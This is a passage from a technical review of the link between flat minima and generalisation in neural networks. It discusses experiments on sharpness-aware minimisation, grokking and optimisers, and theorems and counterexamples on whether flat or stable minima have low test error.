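These gains are substantial, and they persist on networks that already use strong methods against overfitting. They show that SAM lowers test error on these tasks, but not that flatter minima are the cause, since SAM changes the whole path of training.

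Two experimental results count against the simple explanation. The update in step 4 ignores how the uphill move depends on w. When Foret and colleagues included that dependence, which follows the gradient of the SAM objective more closely, test performance got worse. SAM also worked better when each of several processors made its own uphill move using only its share of the batch. The bound that motivates SAM uses the loss on the whole training set, so following the theory more closely seems to work less well.

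### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, measured how SAM and other common methods affect sharpness. For each of ten random starts, they trained a network with every method, using the same initial weights and data order. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A higher relative flatness value means a sharper solution. The training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the gap they report between the two.

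| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest network did worst and the sharpest did best. The Fisher–Rao norm, which is also unaffected by rescaling between layers, gave the same order. Results for VGG networks and vision transformers were broadly similar, and Mason-Williams and colleagues report that the pattern extends to language data.

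Sharper networks were not always more accurate, though, when SAM's radius ρ was varied without augmentation. At ρ = 0.25, relative flatness (higher means sharper) was 4,876 and test accuracy was 83.5%. At ρ = 0.5, relative flatness was similar, at 4,156, but accuracy fell to 62.9%. At ρ = 0.0025, the network was flatter than the baseline, with a relative flatness of 22, and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%.

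These comparisons hold the number of epochs fixed but not the training loss. The baseline finished with a loss of 0.0001, so it was extremely confident in its predictions, and confidence lowers relative flatness as it does adaptive sharpness. Augmentation makes the training data harder to fit, so the networks trained with it were probably less confident. Some of the 84-fold difference between augmentation and the baseline may therefore be due to this difference in confidence.

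They also trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% random labels, and here the training losses were nearly equal, between 0.00010 and 0.00011. All the networks fit their labels perfectly. Relative flatness, which is higher for sharper networks, rose from 34 with correct labels to 47 with fully random ones, so the networks that had learned less about the correct labels were sharper. This increase is tiny compared with the effect of augmentation, where the relation between sharpness and test error is reversed. A threshold on relative flatness that worked for one comparison would therefore fail for the other.

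Sharpness also depends on the task. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of synthetic points and varied the gap between the rings. Sharpness rose as the gap narrowed, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. They suggest that a minimum can be sharp because the function has to draw a tight boundary, whether or not the function is correct.

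### Grokking and training against flatness

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, and then its test accuracy rises sharply. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) followed one network through grokking to see whether flatness appears when the network fits its training data or when it starts to do well on new data.

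In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. They used half of the examples for training and half for testing. The relative flatness measure stayed high while the network only fit its training data, then fell sharply when test accuracy began to rise. A measure of how tightly the network clusters examples of the same class started to fall earlier.

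The timing suggests a link, but both changes could have a common cause. The training used strong weight decay, for example, which keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted its data. Han and colleagues therefore intervened as well. They trained networks to minimise

cross-entropy − λκ

where κ is relative flatness, so the training rewarded sharpness. They ran this on CIFAR-10, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five levels of sentiment. For SST-5 they fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2.

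Training accuracy still came close to 100%, but accuracy on held-out data fell in every case. The last column of the table lists the highest value that κ could take under the settings used.

| Task and network | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, training for sharpness | κ when training for sharpness | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 43% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
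| SST-5, TinyBERT | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| SST-5, DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

The last column follows from how they computed κ. Their proxy was the one Opazo criticised, ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), where W holds the last layer's weights, h the features and p the predicted probabilities. They fixed ‖h‖ at 1 and capped ‖W‖, with a cap of 50 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, 1 − ‖p‖² is at most 0.9, so κ is at most 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250. It reaches this value only if the network gives every class the same probability.

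A value of 2,210 therefore means the network had low confidence in its predictions. Its average probability for the most likely class was at most about 22%, or roughly 42% if the reported value was computed from the halved class scores that Han and colleagues used in the penalty. Even in the second case, the average cross-entropy on the training data was at least about 0.87, whereas normal training brought it close to zero. The intervention changed confidence and training loss as well as flatness, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to sharpness alone.

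When Han and colleagues removed the penalty on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, κ fell to 1.9 and accuracy recovered to about 78%. They compare this recovery to grokking. However, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, made it decline over time and added weight decay at the same point, and these changes may have contributed to the recovery.

They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for good generalisation. A strict version of this claim is hard to reconcile with one of their runs, in which λ was 0.001 instead of 0.01 and κ stayed high, but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. They also report that pushing networks toward lower κ does not improve generalisation much, and suggest that the measure may be more useful for diagnosing networks than as a training target.

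The language models in these experiments are small, and the tasks are classification. Han and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to large language models. Pretraining would also require a different test, because a model trained on most of its text only once has almost no generalisation gap for flatness to predict. The test there would be whether flatness predicts something else, such as the model's performance after fine-tuning.

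### The same optimiser or different ones

Flatness predicts test error better when the networks differ very little. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, Adam and two versions of Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the singular values of each layer's update roughly equal. They tuned each optimiser's settings, then used it to train a convolutional network 64 times on CIFAR-10.

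With a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap within every optimiser, at 0.45 to 0.69, so it accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. The largest Hessian eigenvalue correlated more weakly, at 0.27 to 0.49.

The relationship between adaptive sharpness and the generalisation gap did not hold across optimisers. Networks trained with Adam had more than twice the adaptive sharpness of those trained with one version of Muon, but their average gap was smaller, at 4 percentage points compared with 7. Čović and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptive sharpness still depends partly on how an optimiser arranges the weights.

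The correlation within each optimiser also disappeared when the learning rate declined during training, which is the more common practice and gave higher accuracy for all four optimisers. One possible reason is that the gap varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 5.1 points at a fixed learning rate. A fixed learning rate also keeps the weights moving until training ends, so a run could by chance stop at a point that is both sharper and less accurate.

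Lower sharpness can accompany both lower test error and a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so it matters which of the two one wants to predict. For Adam, the declining learning rate cut adaptive sharpness by about 70% and raised accuracy on held-out data from 87% to 92%. But training accuracy rose more, from 91% to 99%, so the gap grew from 4 to 7 points.

### When the correlation holds

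The evidence that flatness correlates with test error is strongest among networks with the same architecture, training data and optimiser and about the same training loss. Training loss should be similar because confidence alone can make a classifier look flat. The evidence is also stronger when the networks differ in batch size, learning rate or weight decay than when they differ in dropout or augmentation. Even these controls don't guarantee a correlation, as the runs with a declining learning rate show.

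Under such conditions, flatness can help rank similar networks, but it adds little information beyond the training settings. It is a poor basis for comparing networks trained by different methods. The interventions also don't show that flatness causes low test error, because SAM often lowers test error while raising measured sharpness, and training for sharpness also made the networks much less confident.

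## Whether flatness can guarantee low test error

Experiments show how often flatness and low test error occur together, but only a proof can show that one must lead to the other. The theorems on this question bear on three claims of different strength:

- **Every flat minimum generalises.** Any solution whose sharpness is below some threshold has low test error.
- **The flattest minima generalise.** Among all solutions that fit the training data, those with the lowest possible sharpness have low test error.
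- **Flatness helps on typical data.** Flatter solutions tend to do better on the problems for which people actually train networks.

Rescaling the weights is a much bigger problem for the claim that every flat minimum has low test error than for the claim that the flattest one does. In the two-weight network y = abx, rescaling can raise the Hessian trace, a² + b², without limit but cannot lower it below 2|ab|. This lower limit depends only on the function the network computes, so it is a fair basis for comparing functions.

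### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies models trained to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of that matrix's entries. The model's estimate is X = LRᵀ, where L and R are matrices of weights, and training minimises the squared error on the measurements. If L and R have enough columns, many different estimates fit the measurements perfectly.

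If a 2 × 2 matrix has three entries equal to 1 and the fourth, t, is missing, every value of t fits the known entries. When the loss is the sum of the squared errors, the lowest Hessian trace of any solution is 13.9 for t = 0, 12 for t = 1 and 16 for t = 2. The flattest solution across all values of t has t = 1, which makes the two rows equal.

This happens because the sum of the squared entries of L and R is at least twice the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of LRᵀ, just as a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. Ding and colleagues show that the flattest solutions minimise a reweighted nuclear norm among the matrices that fit the measurements. A small nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices, in which every row is a combination of a few basic rows.

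They call a solution flat if it has the lowest Hessian trace of all exact fits, with an adjustment when the matrix is not square. Suppose the true matrix is d × d with rank r, and the measurements use random normal weights. Once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times rd, every flat solution very probably gives the true matrix, however many columns L and R have. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 has 10,000 entries but can be recovered from a constant times 200 measurements. For missing entries, as in the small example, they prove only approximate recovery, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact.

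The theory also covers networks of squaring units. With 100 inputs, 5,050 examples are enough to make every solution with zero training loss correct. If the d inputs are normally distributed and the correct outputs come from a network with r units, the flattest solutions need only a constant times rd examples, which is a constant times 200 for 100 inputs and two units. Between these two numbers, some solutions with zero training loss are wrong on new data, and choosing the flattest avoids them. But minimising the ordinary nuclear norm, which amounts to penalising large weights, needs about the same number of examples, so these theorems show no clear advantage of flatness over small weights.

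### Large steps with a single input

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about all sufficiently flat solutions, not just the flattest. It covers networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases, trained on noisy labels. It defines a solution as stable if the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian there is at most 2/η, the limit above which gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle.

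The function f that such a network computes is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, every stable solution satisfies

Σ g(t) · |change of slope at t| ≤ 1/η − ½ + √(2L)

where the sum is over the kinks t, and L is half the mean squared error on the training data. The factor g(t) depends on how many training inputs lie on each side of the kink and how far away they are.

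The proof splits the Hessian into two parts. The first is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training examples, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is at least one plus twice the sum above, because a small change to a unit's weights alters the output on every example for which that unit is on. The second part depends on the training errors and is at most 2√(2L) in size.

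If the inputs are evenly spread, g is 0.14 at the centre but only 0.00017 at t = 0.9, because few examples lie beyond that point. With η = 0.5 and a training loss near zero, the right-hand side is 1.5. The slope can then change by at most about 11 in total if all the kinks are at the centre, but by about 8,700 if they are all at 0.9. The theorems on new data therefore leave out the edges of the range, and for evenly spread inputs they can cover the middle two thirds.

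Within such an interval, the generalisation gap of every stable solution with bounded outputs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. Suppose also that the weights and the true function's total change of slope are bounded, and that the network fits the training data there at least as well as the true function does. Then the network's mean squared distance from the true function is about n^(−4/5), the best possible rate for such functions. With 10,000 examples, this rate gives 0.0006, ignoring constants, compared with 0.002 for the best kernel method. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds a solution with such a low training loss, but it did in their experiments.

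Stable solutions cannot fit noisy labels exactly unless the learning rate is very small. Suppose that n evenly spaced inputs, about 2/n apart, have pure noise of standard deviation σ as labels. The lines joining neighbouring data points then have slopes of about σn/2, and the slope changes by about σn at each of the n points, for a total change of about σn². The largest Hessian eigenvalue of any exact fit is therefore at least of order σn². Gradient descent can settle on such a fit only if its learning rate is about 1/n² or less, which is about one in a million for 1,000 examples.

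Rescaling does not undermine these results, because no distribution of weights between the layers can make a function with too many sharp bends stable.

### Why the guarantee weakens with more inputs

Leaving out the edges is reasonable when the input has one dimension, but most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The outer tenth of the radius contains 10% of evenly spread points in one dimension and 65% in ten. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses the whole of a d-dimensional ball of radius one, with inputs spread evenly over it.

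The same kind of inequality holds, but the factor for a unit that switches on at distance t from the centre is now about (1 − |t|)^(d+2). A unit that is zero until t = 0.9 and rises to 1 at the surface needs a slope of 10, so it adds about 10 × 0.1^(d+2) to the sum. This is 0.01 for d = 1 and 10⁻¹¹ for d = 10. The number of separate caps that fit around the surface also grows exponentially with d. A stable network can therefore have a huge number of tall spikes near the surface, each affecting only a few training examples.

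A network can meet the limit on curvature with hidden units that are active for very few examples, instead of with small weights. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. A network that fits the noise this way is flat but performs badly on new inputs.

They prove that the generalisation gap of stable solutions still goes to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. They also prove that for some sources of data, the worst stable solution has a gap of at least about n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4), whatever the value of d. Ignoring constants, which may depend on d, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 with ten inputs requires about 10,000 examples if the guarantee is based on small weights, and at least 316,000 if it is based on flatness. With 100 inputs, a guarantee based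 on flatness requires at least 10⁵⁰ examples.

In one experiment, they trained networks of 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs each. The true function was linear, and the noise had variance 1. With a learning rate of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian stayed near the stability limit of 2.2, and each unit was active for at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was 1.105, compared with 0.055 when they used a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay.

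Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.083 against the true function, so the flat network had learned mostly noise and the other network was only somewhat better than a constant. The comparison also changed two settings at once. But separate runs showed the predicted dependence on dimension. With five inputs instead of one, the error of networks trained without weight decay fell only like n^(−0.1), while with weight decay it fell faster than n^(−0.5).

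### A network that memorises and is as flat as possible

The results on stable solutions use a sharpness threshold, so they leave open whether the flattest solutions are better. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that the answer can depend on whether the hidden units have biases. Each input has d coordinates, all 1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. The paper uses networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, mean squared error as the loss, and the Hessian trace as the measure of sharpness.

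In a network without biases, every flattest interpolating solution has a population loss of at most about d/n once n exceeds about d log d. If the network has biases, some of the flattest solutions output zero on every input outside the training set.

The construction uses one hidden unit per training example. At an exact fit, the trace is 2/n times the sum of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the examples. Let R = √(d + 1), the length of an input with an extra 1 added for the bias. An active unit with output weight a and activation h contributes a²R² + h² to ‖∇f(x)‖², which is at least 2R|a|h. The terms ah add up to the label, which is 1 or −1, so ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least 2R for every training example. The trace of any interpolating solution is therefore at least 4R, which is 22.3 when d = 30.

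Now give training example xᵢ, with label yᵢ, the hidden unit

max(0, √R(xᵢ·x/2 − d/2 + 1))

and the output weight yᵢ/√R. When x = xᵢ, the product xᵢ·x is d and the unit outputs √R, so the network outputs yᵢ. Changing any of the inputs lowers xᵢ·x by at least 2, which turns the unit off. The network is therefore right on every training example and outputs zero everywhere else. Each example has one active unit, which contributes a²R² + h² = R + R, so the trace is exactly 4R.

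A network that has learned the rule can have the same trace. It needs four units, one for each combination of signs s₁ and s₂:

max(0, √R(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ − 1))

with output weight s₁s₂/√R. Exactly one of these is on for any input, and its output is correct. The trace is the same because it depends on the gradient at each training example separately, not on how many examples share a unit.

Other measures do distinguish the two networks, but the largest eigenvalue wrongly favours the memorising one. With 30 inputs and 100 examples, it is 0.22 for the memorising network and about 3 for the correct one, because many examples depend on each of the correct network's units. The squared weights add up to about 113,000 in the memorising network and 68 in the correct one, so a penalty on the weights would favour the correct one.

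Wen and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with one example per step, because theory suggests that this version lowers the trace. They compared four architectures with 30 inputs, trained on 100 examples. Their simplified batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit by its typical size over the training set, and their simplified layer normalisation rescales the hidden units' outputs together for each example.

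| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for certain training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM's solution was much flatter than the one found by gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions memorise the training data, yet SAM found solutions that generalised almost perfectly, so something other than low trace must explain why it found them.

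### A perfectly flat minimum of a convex loss

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that such failures can occur even when the loss is convex and flatness is measured by more than second derivatives. In its example, the loss is smooth and convex, and a flat minimum is the centre of a ball of radius ρ in which the training loss is exactly zero.

Each example z is a string of 2ⁿ random bits, where n is the number of training examples. The weight vector w has one entry per bit plus one extra entry, v, and the loss on an example is

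½ max(0, √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − ρ)²

A given bit is zero in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with 2ⁿ bits there is about a 63% chance that at least one is zero in all of them. If bit I is, then the point with w_I = 1 and all other weights zero is perfectly flat, because the training loss does not depend on w_I and stays at zero when the other weights move by up to ρ. But bit I equals 1 in half of all new examples, and each of those has a loss of ½(1 − ρ)². With ρ = 0.1, the population loss is 0.20, no matter how large n is.

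When v = ρ and all the other weights are zero, the loss is zero on every possible example, but increasing v by s raises the loss to ½s². This minimum is sharp, but the network still makes no errors on new data.

Like the linear model with weights (1, 10), the flat point fails because the training data do not vary in a direction that matters for new data. Setting all weights to zero would also give a perfectly flat point, and that one would be correct on every new example. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether all the flat minima of a single problem can have high test error.

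They also construct problems on which algorithms that look for flat minima fail. One algorithm updates the weights using the gradient at the point of highest loss within a radius r of them. It can converge to a flat minimum whose population loss does not shrink with more data when the step size is large and r is slightly greater than ρ. SAM, which only approximates that highest-loss point, can fail similarly and can also end at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size has a population loss of order 1/n on problems of this type.

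The expected population loss of either algorithm also has a proven upper bound. After n steps with r close to ρ, it is at most of order β/n + βr²n, where β bounds the curvature. If r is below about 1/n, the second term is no larger than the first.

### Do the counterexamples depend on unusual data?

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) argue in *Flatness and Generalization* that the flattest solutions do generalise on more realistic data. Each input consists of d independent normal variables, and the correct label depends on only a few directions in the input space. The number of training examples, n, equals d. The network has no biases and one hidden layer of at least n units. Its activation is homogeneous of degree c, so doubling a unit's input multiplies its output by 2ᶜ, where c is 1 for ReLU and 2 for squaring units.

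They first remove the effect of rescaling by giving each hidden unit an input weight vector of length one. For ReLU, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach is then about √d times the sum of the absolute output weights. A network whose hidden units point in the relevant directions can fit the labels with a sum of about 1. If the hidden units are nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions, the labels look like noise to them, and fitting the labels takes a sum of about √n. Vardhan and colleagues prove that, for a class of such bad solutions, the trace is at least about

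n^(c/(c+1))

times the minimum, up to logarithmic factors. This ratio is √n for ReLU and n^(2/3) for squaring units, which for 500 examples is about 22 and 63. Rescaling alone therefore cannot turn these bad solutions into flattest ones.

They also state that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has low population loss. This requires labels that a network of the same kind can match very closely and that contain almost no noise. If the width is proportional to n, the standard deviation of the noise must be below 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 examples with labels of typical size 1. They acknowledge that with more noise, even the best interpolating solutions become as sharp as the bad ones.

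They reply that both counterexamples rely on discrete inputs and that the convex one also uses a loss designed for the purpose. The objection to the convex counterexample is fair. Its loss does not come from any ordinary regression or classification task, and the counterexample needs 10¹⁵ weights with only 50 examples. It shows that flatness does not always guarantee low test error, but it gives little reason to expect the same failure in practice.

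The objection to the memorising network is wrong. The theorem of Wen and colleagues requires only that every training input be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This is certain for normal inputs when n = d, although Vardhan and colleagues call it unlikely. In d dimensions, d random normal points are always the corners of their hull, just as three points in a plane are the corners of a triangle unless they lie on a line. A ReLU network with biases can therefore memorise normal inputs at the lowest possible trace, and each of its units can respond to so few inputs that the network outputs zero on nearly all new ones. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with inputs spread evenly over a ball, and SAM again did much worse with biases than without.

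Vardhan and colleagues add that their theorems extend to networks with biases, because the flattest solutions set all the biases to zero. But their proof excludes activations that are zero on one side, so it doesn't cover ReLU, the activation in the counterexample.

When n = d, a ReLU network can memorise the training set without biases. Because d random inputs are linearly independent, each input has a weight vector whose product with it is positive and with every other input is slightly negative. A unit with these weights is on for only that training example. Balancing the unit's two layers as before gives the lowest trace any interpolating solution can have. On a new input, each unit has an even chance of being on, so the output is a sum of many unrelated terms. With 100 inputs and the label max(0, x₁), the average output on new inputs is typically in the tens, while the average label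 is 0.4. This example satisfies their assumptions about the data, so the claim that all the flattest solutions generalise is false for ReLU in their setting.

The gap is in how the proof estimates the trace. The estimate is accurate when the hidden weights are chosen without reference to the training inputs, because each ReLU unit is then on for about half of the examples. But the memorising units depend on the training inputs, and each is on for only one example. Vardhan and colleagues list this among their limitations, since their results hold with high probability for a single model and not for all models at once. The example without biases does not contradict the positive result of Wen and colleagues, because that result needs more examples than the network has inputs.

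They did not search for memorising solutions in their experiments either. They chose hidden weights at random with a set degree of alignment to the relevant directions, then computed the output weights that gave the lowest trace. With 100 inputs and 500 examples, the flattest of these solutions generalised for squaring units and for leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero. With ReLU, the flattest solution generalised when the label was a sum of five terms, but not when it was a single ReLU of one direction. It also failed to generalise on a target that depended on 50 directions, which a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate well.

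### Which claims survive

The table compares the main assumptions and conclusions.

| Source | Model and data | Flatness | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Matrix products and squaring units, random normal measurements or inputs | Lowest Hessian trace | The flattest solutions are exactly right, given enough data |
| Qiao and colleagues | ReLU network, one input, noisy labels | Largest eigenvalue at most 2/η | The gap shrinks quickly away from the edges |
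| Liang and colleagues | ReLU network, d inputs spread over a ball | Largest eigenvalue at most 2/η | The gap can shrink extremely slowly when d is large |
| Wen and colleagues | ReLU network, label is a product of two inputs | Lowest Hessian trace | The flattest solutions generalise without biases but can memorise with them |
| Schliserman and colleagues | Smooth convex loss, more than 2ⁿ weights | Zero training loss throughout a ball | A flat minimum can be bad and a sharp one perfect |
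| Vardhan and colleagues | Homogeneous units, normal inputs, almost no noise | Trace within a constant factor of the lowest | The flattest solutions generalise if the hidden weights do not depend on the training inputs |

Flat minima do not always generalise. In one-dimensional regression, flatness gives a useful guarantee, because a limit on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue restricts the learned function over most of the data. With many input dimensions, flatness guarantees only that the gap between training and test error eventually vanishes as the dataset grows, which may take more data than anyone could collect.

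Whether the flattest minima generalise depends on the model. A squaring unit responds to almost every input, so a network cannot use it to fit one example without affecting the others. A ReLU unit can be off for all but one training example if it has a bias or if the input dimension is at least the number of examples. The Hessian of the training loss then contains no information about what that unit does on inputs outside the training set. A theorem showing that the flattest ReLU networks generalise therefore has to rule out such units, for instance by assuming enough examples relative to the input dimension or by limiting the size of the weights.

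These theorems don't settle whether flatness helps on typical data, because a flat minimum with high test error matters in practice only if training reaches it. In the experiments, SAM memorised with one architecture and learned the rule with another, although both had memorising solutions of minimal trace. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that, even in a simple model, the right measure of sharpness depends strongly on the data, and that this dependence is poorly understood for realistic data. The evidence therefore supports a link between flatness and low test error only as an empirical regularity among similar networks, and explaining that regularity requires knowing which minima a training algorithm reaches.

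## How training selects among solutions that fit equally well

In the two-weight example, gradient descent can reach either the good solution or the bad one, depending on where it starts. The only training input is (1, 0), so the training loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² and training changes only w₁. Gradient descent started at (0, 0) ends at the correct weights, (1, 0), but if it starts at (0, 10) it ends at (1, 10), which does little better than guessing. Both runs use the same data and algorithm and have the same training loss at every step.

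### The closest fit to the start

When a linear model can fit the training data exactly, gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the exact fit closest to where it started. If it starts from zero, this is the fit with the shortest weight vector. In any linear model, the gradient of the training loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change in the weights is too. Any other exact fit differs from the endpoint by a vector perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to that change, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is farther from the start.

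SGD and momentum have the same property because their steps are sums of the same gradients, but Adam does not, because it rescales each weight's step separately. For example, if the only training input is (2, 1) with label 1, gradient descent starting with both weights at zero ends at (0.4, 0.2). Adam moves both weights equally and ends at about (0.33, 0.33).

The closest fit is not always a good one. If the correct output were x₁ + 10x₂, the training input (1, 0) would still have the label 1, but only the run from (0, 10) would end at the correct weights. A short weight vector is right in the original example only because the second input does not affect the correct output.

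A small weight penalty removes the dependence on the starting point. Adding ½λ‖w‖² to the loss leaves a single stationary point, at (1/(1 + λ), 0), which is (0.99, 0) for λ = 0.01. But it shrinks w₂ slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ is within 1% of its final value after 44 steps, while w₂ has only fallen from 10 to 9.57. Reducing w₂ to 0.1 takes about 4,600 steps, so anyone who stops when the training loss levels off still gets the bad solution.

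### Maximum margin

Soudry and colleagues also showed that when a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy on separable data, its growing weights approach the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An example whose correct class leads by m affects the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, so an example with a lead of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a lead of 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore eventually determine its direction. The initial weights don't affect the limit, but they can matter for a long time because the distance from the limiting direction shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps.

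The limit also depends on the model's parameterization. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) discusses diagonal networks, which are linear models where each coefficient βⱼ is a product of weights, one from each layer. If gradient descent trains an ordinary linear model on a single example (1, 2) with a positive label, the coefficient vector ends up pointing along (1, 2). In a two-layer diagonal network, its direction tends toward (0, 1), which leaves out the smaller input.

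This happens because each coefficient grows in proportion to its current size. If all the weights start at α, then β₁ and β₂ grow like α²e²ᵗ and α²e⁴ᵗ on a suitable time scale, so β₂ is always β₁²/α². If training stops when the score β₁ + 2β₂ reaches 10, the coefficients are (0.22, 4.89) with α = 0.1 and (2, 4) with α = 1. Both solutions have the same training loss, but the model with α = 0.1 barely uses the first input. The size of the starting weights can therefore change which inputs the model relies on.

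Moon and colleagues prove that, under the standard form of SAM, a two-layer diagonal network that reaches zero loss has the same kind of limit as under gradient descent. They also found that the network can rely mainly on the smaller inputs at first and shift to the larger ones only as training continues, so the limit can be misleading about how the network behaves earlier in training.

### Where these results stop

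There is no equally simple description of which solution training selects in deep networks. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists results in which gradient descent favours small weights under the squared loss, large margins under the logistic loss, and low-rank matrices in linear networks. Lyu and Li extended the margin result to some deep networks, including ReLU networks without biases, for training that continues after the network has fitted the data. But their result guarantees only a first-order stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem, which may not be the best solution.

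The closest-fit result carries over to extremely wide networks. With suitable scaling, their weights move so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Huang and Deng (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that training then acts like kernel regression, a linear method on fixed features. They call this regime lazy because the hidden features barely change. The regime therefore excludes feature learning, in which a network builds new features from the data.

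### Noise that keeps training moving

Under the squared loss, ordinary SGD stops at any exact fit, whatever its test error, because the gradient on every example is zero there. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study a version that adds a fresh random error of σ or −σ to each label at every step. This noise keeps the weights jittering around the exact fit. On average, this jitter moves the weights slowly toward lower curvature, as it does at the edge of stability.

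They prove that if training starts close enough to an exact fit, it comes close to a stationary point of

f(w) + (ησ²/B)R(w), where R(w) = −(1/(2η)) Σ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

within a polynomial number of steps. Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small η, R is a quarter of the Hessian trace. For larger η it penalises the largest eigenvalues more heavily. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 19 adds 58 times as much as an eigenvalue of 1.

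Damian and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, without augmentation or weight decay. They started from two networks that fitted the training data perfectly. One, trained with full-batch gradient descent, had a test accuracy of 76%. The other, trained from an adversarial start that had been fitted to random labels, had a test accuracy of 48%. They then trained both with SGD, flipping each label with probability 0.2. The first network reached the accuracy of normal SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of that accuracy. The Hessian trace fell as test accuracy rose.

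Two networks with perfect training accuracy thus became much better without any new data. But flipping labels changes the average loss as well as adding noise. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.2, the average loss is lowest when the correct class leads by ln 4, or 1.39. A network trained close to zero loss has much larger leads, so neither starting network was at a minimum of the new loss, and ordinary gradient descent on that loss may have caused part of the improvement. Training on the average loss without random flips would separate the two effects.

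The drift can lower test error only where curvature is related to test error. In the two-weight linear model, label noise moves only w₁, and the Hessian is the same at every solution. A run at (1, 10) therefore keeps its bad second weight. In the network y = abx, label noise would move the weights from (10, 0.1) toward (1, 1), but this would not change any predictions.

### Drawing solutions at random

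According to the volume hypothesis, among settings of the weights that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up most of the space. If so, the training algorithm would matter much less. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* offers early support for the hypothesis. It reports that a VGG13 network generalised far better than a linear model whether trained with any of 11 gradient methods or either of two non-gradient ones.

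Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the idea with a method called guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeated this until a network classified every training example correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images because larger sets would take too many guesses. Coin tosses match 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

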